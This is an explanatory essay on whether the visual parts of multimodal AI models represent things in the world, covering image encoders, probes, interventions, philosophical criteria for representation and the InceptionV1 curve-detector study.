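# Do the visual parts of multimodal AI models represent things in the world?

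## What is being asked about the visual parts of a model?

A multimodal model is an AI system that accepts images as well as text and replies in words. It converts each image into long lists of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, often say that some of these numbers represent edges and others represent curves, faces or places. Philosophers of mind have long disagreed about when a state inside a brain represents something outside it, and about what determines which thing it represents. Both disagreements also apply to artificial networks, where researchers can inspect and change any of the numbers.

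### From a photograph to an answer

Suppose a user gives a model an 800-by-800-pixel photograph of a cat on a red chair and asks where the cat is. The file holds three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue, or 1.92 million in all. The *image encoder*, usually a network called a vision transformer, turns these into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) describes the steps for Qwen3.8, a recent model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

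The encoder cuts the photograph into 2,500 *patches* of 16 by 16 pixels and multiplies the 768 numbers in each patch by a table of learned weights to get one vector per patch. At this point the vector for a patch on the cat's ear depends on nothing outside that patch. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer takes in a set of vectors and calculates a new set, and the main operation in a transformer layer is attention. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each patch's vector. It matches one patch's query against every patch's key to get a set of weights, then gives that patch the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, write this as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key and softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to one. After several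 such layers the vector at the ear's position also depends on the whiskers, the chair and the wall.

The last step joins the vectors of the four patches in each two-by-two block and passes them through a small two-layer network. For each block, the network outputs a single *visual token*, a vector of 2,048 numbers that stands for a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The photograph yields 625 of these tokens, in 25 rows of 25.

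The finished tokens keep less of the picture than you would expect from those figures. AllSpark Team gave the encoder fine striped patterns that repeated twice per token, then the same patterns with light and dark reversed. They measured how far apart the two resulting vectors pointed, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 2 means opposite directions. The distance was 1.42 just after the patches became vectors and 0.07 in the finished tokens. Swapping the light and dark in fine stripes of the cat's fur would presumably leave the token almost unchanged. We therefore can't reliably infer what a part of a network carries from what goes into it.

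The AllSpark Team count the merging step as part of the encoder. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), which describes an earlier model of the same family, treats it as a separate module. This module serves as a *connector*, a small trained layer that maps the encoder's vectors into the space of vectors that the language model accepts as input. The Qwen Team first trained the connector on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar material, keeping the already trained encoder and language model fixed. They then trained all three together. Other developers build connectors differently, and according to *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026), the field has settled on two main designs. A projection, such as the two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5, keeps a token for every patch. A resampler, such as the one in Flamingo, compresses the whole image into a fixed number of vectors (64 in Flamingo),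 which need not correspond to particular patches.

The language model, a network that predicts the next piece of text, receives the 625 visual tokens and then the words of the question. Its layers also use attention, but each position can draw only on positions before it. Since the image normally comes first, as Liu and colleagues point out, the question cannot alter the visual tokens, but the question and answer positions can draw on them at every layer. The model uses the last position to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text. It produces the answer, "on a red chair", one piece at a time.

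The boundary between the visual parts and the language model is less clear than this sequence implies. Qwen3-VL also takes vectors from three intermediate levels of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model. Some recent models, including Google's Gemma 4 12B, NEO and Mono-InternVL, have no separate encoder, so any "visual part" has to be found inside a single network (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026, *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*). Gemma 4 12B cuts the image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels and feeds each to the language model after a single multiplication. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) gave that model the same pictures with matching captions, mismatched captions or none. The vectors for the picture hardly changed with the caption through the first 12 of the model's 48 layers, which the researchers call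 an implicit encoder.

### Components, and three ways to study them

When a layer processes the photograph, it outputs a vector of numbers for each patch, called *activations*. A *unit*, or artificial neuron, is one position in that vector, such as the 917th. A *direction* is a set of weights for combining many units into one score. If h is the vector of activations and d is the direction, the score is h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …, and a unit is the special case in which one entry of d is 1 and the rest are 0.

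Researchers turned to directions because single units were often hard to interpret, since the same unit may respond to several unrelated things. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) describe the usual explanation, which is that a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction, with the directions not quite at right angles. A *sub-network*, or circuit, is larger than a unit or a direction. It consists of a set of parts and the connections through which they jointly carry out some step. "Component" covers all of these, as well as whole layers. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the choice of which kind of component to study is a guess that evidence can overturn; a method that finds meaningful units does not show that the network's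 computation is divided by unit.

One of three tools that recur in this research is the *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. Liu and colleagues, for instance, trained a linear classifier on activations inside the language model to tell which parts of a picture belong to the foreground object. A probe's success shows that the activations vary with the property, but not whether the model uses that variation.

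An *intervention* is a deliberate change that a researcher makes to a model's internal activity to see what changes downstream. The researcher can set a component's activations to zero, increase them, or replace them with activations from another run. Harwath and colleagues used replacement. They passed picture, sound and text through the model's early layers separately, then combined the results and passed them through the remaining layers. On questions that require both the picture and the sound, the model did as well as when it processed all three together from the start. An intervention can show that something depends on a component, though Hu and colleagues caution that the same effect may fit several accounts of what the component does.

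A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that a researcher trains to re-express a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. It rewrites each patch's vector e as approximately

e ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where each d is a direction in the dictionary and each z says how strongly that feature is present. There are usually more directions than e has entries, but for any one patch nearly all of the z's are zero. The hope is that a person can recognise what each feature responds to, the chair's red paint or the cat's ear. Chiaburu and colleagues stress that nothing in the training guarantees this, since it rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features and never consults human concepts.

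### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" is ambiguous. In the post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams collects examples from two of the best-known papers in interpretability. Sometimes a feature is a part of the network, such as a curve detector in an early layer, and sometimes it is something in the picture that a part of the network responds to, such as a dog's snout. To keep the two apart, philosophers distinguish the *vehicle*, the physical or computational state that does the representing, from the *content*, which is what the vehicle represents. A pattern of activation can be a vehicle, as can the ink lines on a map, whose content is the coastline.

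According to Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content*, a representation needs both meaning and causal powers, which it has because it is physically realised. In the model, the activation at the chair's position raises or lowers later activations because of its numerical value, whatever it means. Its meaning matters when someone asks whether it is accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a belief that today is sunny. Whether the belief is true depends on both the weather and what the belief means, since a belief that today is hot might be false on the same day.

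A claim such as "unit 917 represents chairs" answers both whether the unit represents anything and what it represents. Researchers can agree that a unit represents something but disagree about whether it represents dogs or fluffy-looking things. They can also agree on every fact about which pictures activate a unit and still disagree about whether those facts amount to representation.

Researchers disagree about what it takes for one thing to represent another. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, begins with the broadest usage, in which any internal state that varies reliably with something represents it. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. On stricter accounts, the system must also use the information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. Some philosophers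 doubt that representational content exists or that it explains anything, and Schulte (2023) includes their views in his survey of the field, *Mental Content*.

The two questions are separate, but an answer to the first limits what one can say about the second. Baker and colleagues observe that under the generous usage, a state has no single content, because it varies reliably with many things. Their example is a cell in the brain's primary visual cortex that responds where a bright patch meets a dark one. Under the generous usage, the cell represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and a bit of texture.

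### The image or the chair?

The cat photograph contains the same ambiguity. The chair's red wooden back meets a white wall, and some component in the encoder responds strongly to the patches there. Such a component is a *detector*, meaning only that its activity rises reliably when a certain pattern or thing is present. The chair reflected light onto the camera's sensor, the sensor's readings became pixel values, and the encoder's calculation on those values produced the detector's activity. The detector's content is *proximal* if it represents the sudden change of brightness in the image, which is a cause near the network's input, and *distal* if it represents the border of the chair itself, out in the room.

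As long as brightness changes and borders occur together, no observation of the detector's activity will distinguish the proximal reading from the distal one. The two readings differ when a shadow falls across the seat. The brightness changes sharply there and the detector responds, but no object ends. That response is correct on the proximal reading, since the image does contain a change of brightness, but mistaken on the distal reading. A red cushion on the red seat is the opposite case, a real border with hardly any change of brightness. Failing to respond to it would be correct on the proximal reading, but would miss the border on the distal one.

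Philosophers often treat the distal reading of perception in people and animals as a fact that a theory must explain. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, calls it a basic fact that perceptual representations concern external objects, and not light waves or images on the retina. This is hard to explain because objects are not the only causes of these representations. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, asks what makes a mental representation about a snake when a snake-shaped impression on the retina also caused it. Vision models raise the same difficulty, but nobody can assume in advance that their states concern anything beyond the pixels.

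Like simple detectors in early layers, components deep in the network can be interpreted in two ways. One that responds to a whole chair could represent chairs or chair-shaped regions of an image. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask what makes a representation, in an artificial network or a mind, one of cats rather than cat-shaped things.

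### What a label allows a researcher to predict

The choice of label matters in practice because researchers use labels to predict what a model will do. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires a mechanistic explanation of a model's behaviour to be predictive on new examples and testable by interventions. Chiaburu and colleagues scored labels on the first requirement. They gave a language model captions for the patches of five images that strongly activated a feature, along with the feature's activation at each patch, and had it propose a label. A language model then received that label and patch captions from ten other images, five that strongly activated the feature and five chosen at random, and had to predict the activation at every patch. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so a label scores highly when it helps predict how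 the feature responds to images that were not used to choose the label.

Two labels can fit the same pictures but predict different responses to new ones. Suppose a researcher has watched a component respond to hundreds of kitchen chairs. The label "chair detector" suggests that it will also respond to a beanbag chair. The label "detector of a flat surface on four legs" suggests that it will ignore the beanbag chair and respond to a coffee table.

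The label a researcher gives a component also affects where they locate an error and which part of the model they try to repair. Suppose the model reports a cat on a chair when the cat is on a coffee table, and the researcher finds that the component is highly active. If the component represents chairs, it is wrong, and the researcher might look for tables mislabeled as chairs in the training data. If it represents flat surfaces on legs, it is correct, and the error occurs later, when the network chooses the word "chair".

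A bare description of the arithmetic less obviously supports such reasoning. The weights and pixel values fix every activation, so anyone with a copy of the network can compute exactly what a component will do with a given photograph. But the multiplications are correct whether the cat is on a chair or a table, so the arithmetic alone does not mark either case as an error. It also gives no way to predict how the component will respond to a new photograph without running the network again. A sceptic can reply that the label is only shorthand for a record of which pictures activate the component, and that the standard of error comes from the researcher, who knows what a chair is and wants the model to recognise one.

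## What separates a representation from a mere cause?

Every state inside a network has causes, and most have effects. For "chair detector" to mean more than "component that chairs activate", the component must do something besides respond to chairs. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what else it must do, and some require nothing else.

### Information, usable information and used information

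Baker and colleagues sort the ways researchers use the word "representation" into three levels. Level 1 is the generous usage, in which a state represents whatever it carries information about. Any function of the data counts as long as it is not constant, so every vector in an image encoder represents the photograph. This usage is common in machine learning, and it lets researchers compare layers without first settling a philosophical question. They can ask whether a layer keeps everything a task requires and discards the rest. A layer that doesn't do this still counts as a representation, though a worse one.

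Level 1 doesn't allow for misrepresentation, though. Baker and colleagues imagine a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The wearer reaches left for something on the right, so their visual system seems to misrepresent where it is. But their internal states depend on the scene as closely as anyone else's, so this doesn't count as an error under Level 1. The dependence also runs both ways. If the greenness of a leaf carries information about past sunlight, the sunlight also carries information about the leaf, so by this standard each represents the other.

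Level 2 requires that the information could help the system. It has to be relevant to the system's goals and in a format that some later process could read. The texture of a maze's walls is irrelevant to a rat looking for food, unless the rat might climb out. The retina's output is the standard example of a bad format. It contains information about which object is in view, since it is the rest of the visual system's only source of visual information, but no simple decoder can read the object's identity from it. The brain has to process the signal further before a weighted sum of neural activity can distinguish cats from dogs.

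Processing an image cannot add information about the scene to what the pixels already contain, and most processing loses some. At Level 1, which concerns only information, a layer of an image encoder can therefore never improve on its input. Later layers can still improve on earlier ones at Level 2, because they put the existing information into a form that the next stage can use.

Specifying a system's task also makes it possible to say when the system is wrong. Suppose a face-responsive region of the brain reacts to an electric socket exactly as it does to a face. At Level 1, the region represents "a face or something face-like" and is right both times. If its task is to identify other people, the response to the socket is a mistake. The drawback is that the researcher supplies both the task and the decoder. Baker and colleagues point out that a sufficiently specialised decoder could read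 object identity from the retina, and that the rest of our visual system is such a decoder. They compare the retina's output to an encrypted file, which represents its original text only for someone with the key. A state that some decoder could read may also have no effect on what the system does.

Level 3 therefore counts only states that the system uses. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is drifting, many parts of its nervous system carry information about direction. Neuroscientists single out one area, MT, partly because interfering with it changes the monkey's judgement. At this level, a researcher can also trace a mistake to a particular state. If a hand closes on empty air, some internal state presumably had the effect it normally has when an object is there. The prism glasses produce a slightly different kind of error, which Baker and colleagues call misuse. The information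 about the object's position is intact and readable, but the arm makes the wrong movement with it.

Level 3 has its own problems. It leaves out states that will matter only later, such as a phrase in a foreign language that someone has memorised by sound but does not yet understand. A state's causal role also doesn't settle what the state represents. Researchers have known for decades that cells in a frog's brain respond to small dark moving spots and drive its strike at prey, but they still argue over whether those cells represent food or small moving objects. Affecting behaviour isn't enough to make something a representation either, since a stroke could change how the frog attacks prey without representing anything.

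Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, which they think suit different research projects. But in an informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, some visitors to their poster said they thought about representation at a higher level than they published at, and nobody reported the reverse. So researchers sometimes mean more by "representation" than their published evidence could support.

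### Harding's three criteria

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the stricter notion into a set of experiments. She writes about language models, but her setting is general. A system performs a task, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. The researcher cuts the system at some layer. The upstream part turns each input into an activation vector h, and the downstream part turns h into an output. For the photograph of the cat, the upstream part might be the first half of the image encoder, and the downstream part everything from there to the words "on a red chair". The activations at the cut represent a property Z if they meet three criteria:

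- *Information*: across the task's inputs, the activations carry information about Z.
- *Use*: the system draws on that information in performing the task.
- *Misrepresentation*: for some input, the activation vector could at least in principle get Z wrong.

Harding takes these from existing philosophical accounts and calls them building blocks for a theory, because philosophers spell them out differently. She adds that practitioners could treat them as rough necessary and sufficient conditions.

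The usual measure for the first criterion is *mutual information*, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the entropy of Z, the uncertainty about the property before we see the activations, and H(Z | h) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. For example, the entropy of a fair coin flip is one bit. If the activations are independent of the property, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero. Yetman (2025) notes in *Representation in large language models* that mutual information is symmetric, so smoke carries as much information about fire as fire does about smoke.

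Researchers can rarely calculate H(Z | h) directly because each vector contains thousands of numbers. Instead, they train a probe on some inputs and test it on others. The probe's expected loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the truth, cannot be lower than H(Z | h), so a low loss guarantees a minimum amount of mutual information. A probe's failure is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, because the vector may contain it in a form that the probe is too simple to read.

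A probe's high accuracy can also mislead. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe probes that other researchers had trained on a language model's activations to tell true sentences from false ones. The probes scored above 80% on a set of common facts, but only between 40% and 60% when the set also included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". They had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Yetman replies that such a correlate still carries information about the property, if only indirectly. That is correct for the Information criterion, and it is one reason the criterion establishes so little by itself.

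A researcher can test Use with Harding's *ablate* intervention, which makes the property harder to read from the activation vector while leaving the other information in it alone. If the system uses the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the property. In an example Harding borrows from a referee, a language model continues "the man with the children", giving 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are". If a researcher erases the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, each word should get about 50%. If the model switches to "was" instead, the output may be worse, but the change has nothing to do with number. Similarly, erasing left and right from a visual token should make the model confuse left with right but not stop it from recognising the cat.

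Nobody knows how the downstream part reads the vector, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for it. An intervention qualifies only if it makes the output of every plausible probe for the property less certain and leaves the outputs of probes for other properties nearly unchanged. No experiment can check every probe or every other property, so she treats this as an ideal that real experiments approach to different degrees.

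To test for Misrepresentation, a researcher can start from a mistake the system already makes. Suppose BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Harding's *correct* intervention shifts the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving everything else unchanged. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the result fits the researcher's suspicion. A researcher can also induce an error by pushing the activations towards a false label and checking whether the predicted mistake follows. An easier method, the interchange intervention, copies in activations from a different input, but it assumes that the model represented that input correctly.

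### A worked example: the cat unit

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher shows an image encoder 500 pictures with a cat and 500 without, and records when one unit fires.

| | Unit fires | Unit stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 500 cat images | 450 | 50 |
| 500 other images | 50 | 450 |

Before looking at the unit, the researcher has one bit of uncertainty about whether a picture contains a cat. When the unit fires, the chance of a cat is 450 out of 500, or 0.9, so the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits. When the unit is silent, the chance is 0.1 and the remaining uncertainty is the same. The unit therefore carries about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about whether a picture contains a cat.

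A unit with the opposite pattern, firing at 50 of the cats and 450 of the other pictures, would also carry 0.53 bits. Mutual information measures how well one could tell from the unit's activity whether a picture contains a cat, regardless of whether firing indicates a cat or the absence of one, so it cannot reveal the prism wearer's mistake. The figure also depends on how common cats are in the pictures. If only one picture in a hundred contained a cat and the original unit responded at the same rates, it would carry about 0.025 bits, and eleven out of every twelve firings would be false alarms.

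The researcher now sets the unit to zero, shows the model all 1,000 pictures again and asks whether each one contains a cat. None of the model's answers change. The unit meets the Information criterion but not the Use criterion, so by Harding's standard it does not represent cats in this task, although it does at Level 1.

How much the null result shows depends on the rest of the experiment. If the questions had been about the colour of the furniture, nobody would have expected a change. Other units may carry the same information, and the model may use those instead. Harding warns that such back-up mechanisms can hide the effect of an intervention, especially in early layers, where much processing happens between the change and the output. Deleting the unit shows that the model can answer these questions without it. To find out whether the model uses the layer's information about cats, the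 researcher would have to erase that information from the whole vector.

Suppose the 50 false alarms were foxes, small dogs and a toy owl, all with pointed ears. The unit was wrong 50 times if its content is "cat", but right every time if its content is "pointed ears", since the 50 cats it missed may have had their ears hidden. The table, the 0.53 bits and the result of the deletion are the same on both readings. Egan (2018), in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, argues that a theory must give a state a definite content to determine when the state misrepresents. Her example is a state that cats cause, and that a large rat also causes on a dark night. Counting the false alarms as errors therefore assumes an answer to the question of what the unit represents, which in this form is known as the disjunction problem.

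Harding's account gives a second reason for caution. She calls a representation incorrect when it leads the downstream system to treat an input as having a property it lacks. This unit didn't lead anything downstream to treat the foxes as cats, since the answers were the same without it. The unit's response to a fox doesn't match the researcher's label, but it would be the model's error only if the model relied on that response.

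### Erasing one property and disturbing another

Use is the hardest criterion to test cleanly, because the same activations usually carry information about several properties. Harding examines a popular method called *iterative null space projection*. A researcher trains a linear probe to read a property from the activations, then removes the part of every vector that the probe relied on. Traces of the property may remain, so the researcher trains a new probe on what is left and repeats the removal until linear probes can no longer detect the property.

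Her first complaint is that the method removes only what a linear probe can detect. In the work that introduced the method, a non-linear probe could still recover the property afterwards. If the downstream layers can do the same, the information is still available to the model.

The second complaint is more serious for claims about content. Take another invented case, in which each vector has two numbers, x and y. One probe reads "cat" from x alone, and another reads "fur" from 0.8x + 0.6y. A picture of a cat gives the vector (5, 1), so its cat score is 5 and its fur score is 4.6. Erasing "cat" sets x to zero, which lowers the cat score to 0 but also lowers the fur score to 0.6. If the model now fails to report a cat, it may have been using the information about cats or the information about fur, and the researcher cannot tell the intended content from the confounding one. Williams and colleagues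 cite this result as an example of how philosophical criteria can improve experimental practice.

Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more properties than numbers in the vector. Harding's test also requires only that an intervention make the probes less certain, whereas the projection leaves them performing at chance, and a bigger change is more likely to damage something else. She suggests training probes for the properties that should stay the same and penalising interventions that change those probes' outputs. Researchers can also pick inputs that have one property without the other, such as pictures of hairless cats and fur coats. Sometimes neither remedy will work, because two properties always occurred together in the training data and no intervention can alter one without the other. Harding says it may then be indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

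### Does the possibility of error need its own test?

Most philosophers accept that a representation can be wrong. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) uses this to distinguish representation from information, because what one can learn from an object's causal history is always true. Harding also has a practical reason for allowing that representations can be wrong. People who study neural networks often want to know why a network failed, and if it succeeds by representing things correctly, an incorrect representation is an obvious possible cause.

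*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies her criteria to a small network whose task involves judging whether faces show the same expression. One internal variable normally tracks sameness perfectly, and the network needs its value to reach the right output, so the variable meets the Information and Use criteria. In another case, the relevant part of a network treats two different inputs as the same, and the network outputs the wrong label. According to the paper, it is natural to say that the network misrepresents the inputs, and this may help explain the wrong label.

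Yetman does not require that a representation be capable of misrepresenting. His account has four conditions: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He argues that accurate representations lead to failure, and inaccurate ones to success, too often for misrepresentation to explain failure by itself. A driver with an accurate map of Toronto will reliably get lost if the compass is lined up the wrong way round. If the map is wrong about every road except the highways, a driver can still do well by staying on them. He adds that knowledge is a representational state that cannot be false, since nobody can know something untrue.

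The two maps count against a simple rule that correct representations bring success and incorrect ones bring failure. They count less against Harding, who says only that an incorrect representation will typically make performance worse. The second map even depends on her criterion, because a map that is wrong about most of the roads misrepresents them. The point about knowledge is weaker still, because the belief could have been false, even though we would then not have called it knowledge.

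Herrmann and Levinstein drop Harding's misrepresentation criterion for a different reason. They want to know when a language model has something like beliefs, which on their account would be internal representations of whether a sentence is true. They call the criterion redundant for this purpose, because a state that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly, and their test for use already involves switching the marks to see whether the model's performance suffers. Their claim is narrower than Yetman's. It is clear from the start what would count as an error about truth, whereas this was in doubt for the cat unit.

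So neither objection shows that a representation could be incapable of error, but they do cast doubt on whether a researcher who has established Information and Use has anything left to check. One remaining check is whether the proposed content is trivial. For example, a unit in an encoder's first layer computes a weighted sum of pixel values. If someone says that its content is "this weighted sum is high", the unit carries that information perfectly, and later layers may well use it, but the unit can never be wrong unless the computer malfunctions. The third criterion requires the researcher to propose a content that the unit could get wrong, and so to say more than the arithmetic guarantees.

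### Representations and triggers

William Ramsey, a philosopher of cognitive science, doubts that carrying information and playing a causal role are enough to make a state a representation. In a 2007 book, he posed what he calls the job description challenge. Ward (2026) explains that Ramsey separates what makes a physical state function as a representation from what gives it its content. A theory could assign content to every brain state without showing that any of them does a distinctively representational job.

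Ramsey's main target is what he calls the receptor notion, on which a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. Akagi reports in *Representation Re-construed* that Ramsey thinks researchers rely on this notion when they say that edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex and fly-detecting cells in the frog represent things. The notion applies equally to the mechanism by which a Venus flytrap detects its prey, which Ramsey takes as a sign that it is too liberal. Egan lists two of Ramsey's conditions on a good theory that also count against this notion. The theory should not turn plainly non-representational things into representations, and it should not explain representation away by reducing it to "mere causal relays". In a passage that Yetman quotes, Ramsey criticizes the looser use of the term in neural network research, saying that the representational theory of mind is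 turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind".

Harding's criteria are stricter than the receptor notion, but perhaps not strict enough for Ramsey. The flytrap seems to meet all three. The state of its trigger hairs carries information about insects, the trap uses that information to close at the right moment, and someone with a pencil can make it close when no insect is there. Harding could reply that she does not claim the criteria are sufficient, or that the plant does represent insects in a minimal sense. Someone who finds that second conclusion absurd will want a further condition.

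One possible answer is that the system must use the state *because of* what the state is about. Yetman gives the example of a map used to soak up spilled milk. The map carries information about the streets, but that information makes no difference to how it soaks up the milk. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) sets a similar requirement, that operations be sensitive to what a state is about and not only to its place among the system's other states. Harding's requirement that performance should get worse in the expected way tests this idea experimentally, and would exclude the map used on the milk but not the flytrap.

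*A role for representations in inflexible behavior* defends the simpler cases. It argues that even a state whose whole job is to link one input to one output can do representational work, and that researchers can show this by changing the information a state conveys while leaving its causal role as it was. In a vision model, a researcher might shuffle a unit's activations among the pictures. The unit would take the same values as often as before and send them along the same connections, but they would no longer depend on the picture in front of the model. If accuracy fell, the information had mattered. I doubt

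 that this would satisfy Ramsey, though. A doorbell that rang at random would be useless too, and few people would conclude that its button represents visitors.

*Representation Re-construed* instead keeps the receptor notion but restricts it to systems that we think of as organisms, which fits how scientists already talk about frogs. A unit in an image encoder would then count as a representation only if researchers thought of the model as an organism, and interpretability papers do not usually describe models that way. Other philosophers, including Nico Orlandi, require that a representation be able to operate apart from the stimulus that normally produces it. This requirement matters most for early image processing.

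### Representing for one task or for many

Yetman also objects that Harding's criteria apply only relative to a task. By her standard, activations represent cats for the purpose of answering a particular set of questions about a particular set of pictures. He thinks this gives up much of what makes representations useful in explanations. A map of Toronto helps to explain how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how they get between any other two points in the city. If we had to credit them with a separate map for each journey, we would miss what the journeys have in common.

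Harding deliberately makes representation relative to a stipulated task so that she can avoid settling whether a model's states mean anything independently of human interpreters. She thinks an experimenter can set that question aside. There is also no single obvious task to choose, because developers train models in several stages with different objectives, and people then use them for purposes that none of those objectives covered.

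Deleting the cat unit changed no answers to "Is there a cat?", but it might change answers to "What breed is the cat?". If it did, Harding would say that the unit represents cats for the second task but not for the first. Yetman, however, would ask whether the unit supports cat-related behaviour across a wide range of tasks, and questions about breed alone are not a wide range.

Yetman's alternative only partly avoids this problem, because it also needs a specified range of cases, though a broader one than Harding's. He requires *robust* behaviour, and he concedes that how robust a behaviour is depends on the tasks and environments considered. BERT, for example, often judged whether one sentence follows from another based on whether they shared the same words. This shortcut works on many standard datasets but fails on one that researchers built to defeat it, so whether it supports robust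 behaviour depends on which of these datasets the explanation is meant to cover.

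## How do researchers find out what a visual unit detects?

Researchers need evidence that a unit responds to curves or chairs, and not to something that usually accompanies them, before they ask whether the network uses the unit's information about them. The most thorough attempt to gather such evidence concerns ten units in InceptionV1, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into categories. Nick Cammarata and colleagues argued in 2020 that these units detect curves, and Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, considers them probably the best-characterised units in the network.

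InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, an older design than the vision transformer. It applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so each unit produces a grid of activations. The ten units are in an early layer called 3b. Each responds most strongly to curves at one orientation, and more weakly as the curve turns away from it. Nobody trained the network to find curves. Cammarata and colleagues chose these units because they are only slightly more complex than the edge detectors that most researchers already accept, and because curves are easy to draw.

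### Four claims about a curve detector

When one of these units fires strongly, the image nearly always contains a curve. The team thought this was easy to show, and distinguished it from four claims that a sceptic might still dispute.

| Claim | What it means | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | The curve itself makes the unit fire, not something that tends to accompany curves | Feature visualization and attribution |
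| Generality | The unit responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures | Drawn curves |
| Purity | The unit has no second, unrelated function | Hand-labelled images at every level of activation |
| Family | Together, the units cover every orientation | Tuning curves |

"Causality" here refers to what causes the unit's activity. None of the four claims covers the effects of that activity, which are the subject of Harding's Use criterion.

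In *feature visualization*, a researcher starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the unit's activation a(x):

x ← x + η∇a(x)

Here x is the image, ∇a(x) gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the unit's activation, and η is the step size. For the curve units, the procedure always produced pictures of curves, even when the team adjusted it to favor varied images. The team took this as evidence for both causality and purity.

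The image that activates a unit most might be unlike anything else it responds to, so the team also looked at *dataset examples*, ordinary photographs that produced different levels of activation in one unit, 3b:379. The photographs with the highest activations contained curves like those in the visualization. Lower activations came from curves that were too flat or slightly misaligned, and activations near zero came mostly from straight lines. Dataset examples can also change how researchers label a unit. A unit in the next layer looked like a curve detector with odd responses at two other angles, until the team saw that its photographs showed the rims of cups and pans viewed at a slant.

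Many of the photographs that activated 3b:379 most strongly were of clocks, so on these examples alone it might have been a clock detector. To check, the team used *attribution*, which divides a unit's response among its inputs. Before the network sets negative values to zero, the unit's value is a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer, plus a constant. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives its contribution. When the team turned these contributions into pictures, they saw that the unit was responding to the curves in the photographs.

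### Labelling 800 images

Unit 3b:379 is active in about 11% of cases. To find out what activates it, Cammarata's team drew equal numbers of images from each range of activation, since strong responses are rare. Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves more than 45 degrees from the unit's preferred orientation.

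The labels matched the activations well when the unit responded strongly, so a strong response is good evidence of a curve. But strong responses are so rare that most images with curves in the whole dataset would activate the unit weakly or not at all, so the lack of a response is poor evidence that an image has no curve.

Counting images gives most of the weight to cases where the unit does almost nothing. The team instead measured how much each group of images contributed to the unit's expected activation:

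E[a] = Σ a · P(a)

Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 in 10% of cases and 100 in 0.2% of cases. The weak responses are fifty times as common, but they contribute 0.1 to the unit's average activation, while the strong ones contribute 0.2. Researchers use contribution to the average as a measure because larger activations generally have larger effects on later layers. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the activity of unit 3b:379.

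That leaves 45% for images that Cammarata did not label as suitable curves. The team explained this by labelling errors and by noisy images that made the unit misfire. Attribution revealed faint curves in many of the images he had called unrelated, and after looking at hundreds of curves he had begun to see afterimages. This explanation is plausible, but the team used attribution to settle disagreements between Cammarata's labels and the unit's responses. Attribution shows which units in the previous layer drove the response, and some of those are curve detectors too, so a second person's labels would have been a more independent check.

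### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

A *tuning curve* is a graph of a unit's response against one property of the stimulus. Neuroscientists use tuning curves to study brain cells. The team rotated photographs that activated the curve units and recorded the responses of the whole family. Each unit's response peaked at its own angle, and as one unit's response declined, another's increased.

The radius and orientation of curves in photographs aren't measured, so the team also drew curves with known values for both. Some drawings raised the units' activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average. The units responded to a wide range of radii, but their response depended heavily on orientation. It changed little with colour or when the team filled in the shape. Straight edges at the right orientation produced a partial response, as might be expected if an edge is a curve with an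 infinite radius. Corners also produced a partial response if one arm lay along the curve's tangent, and the response grew as the team rounded the corner.

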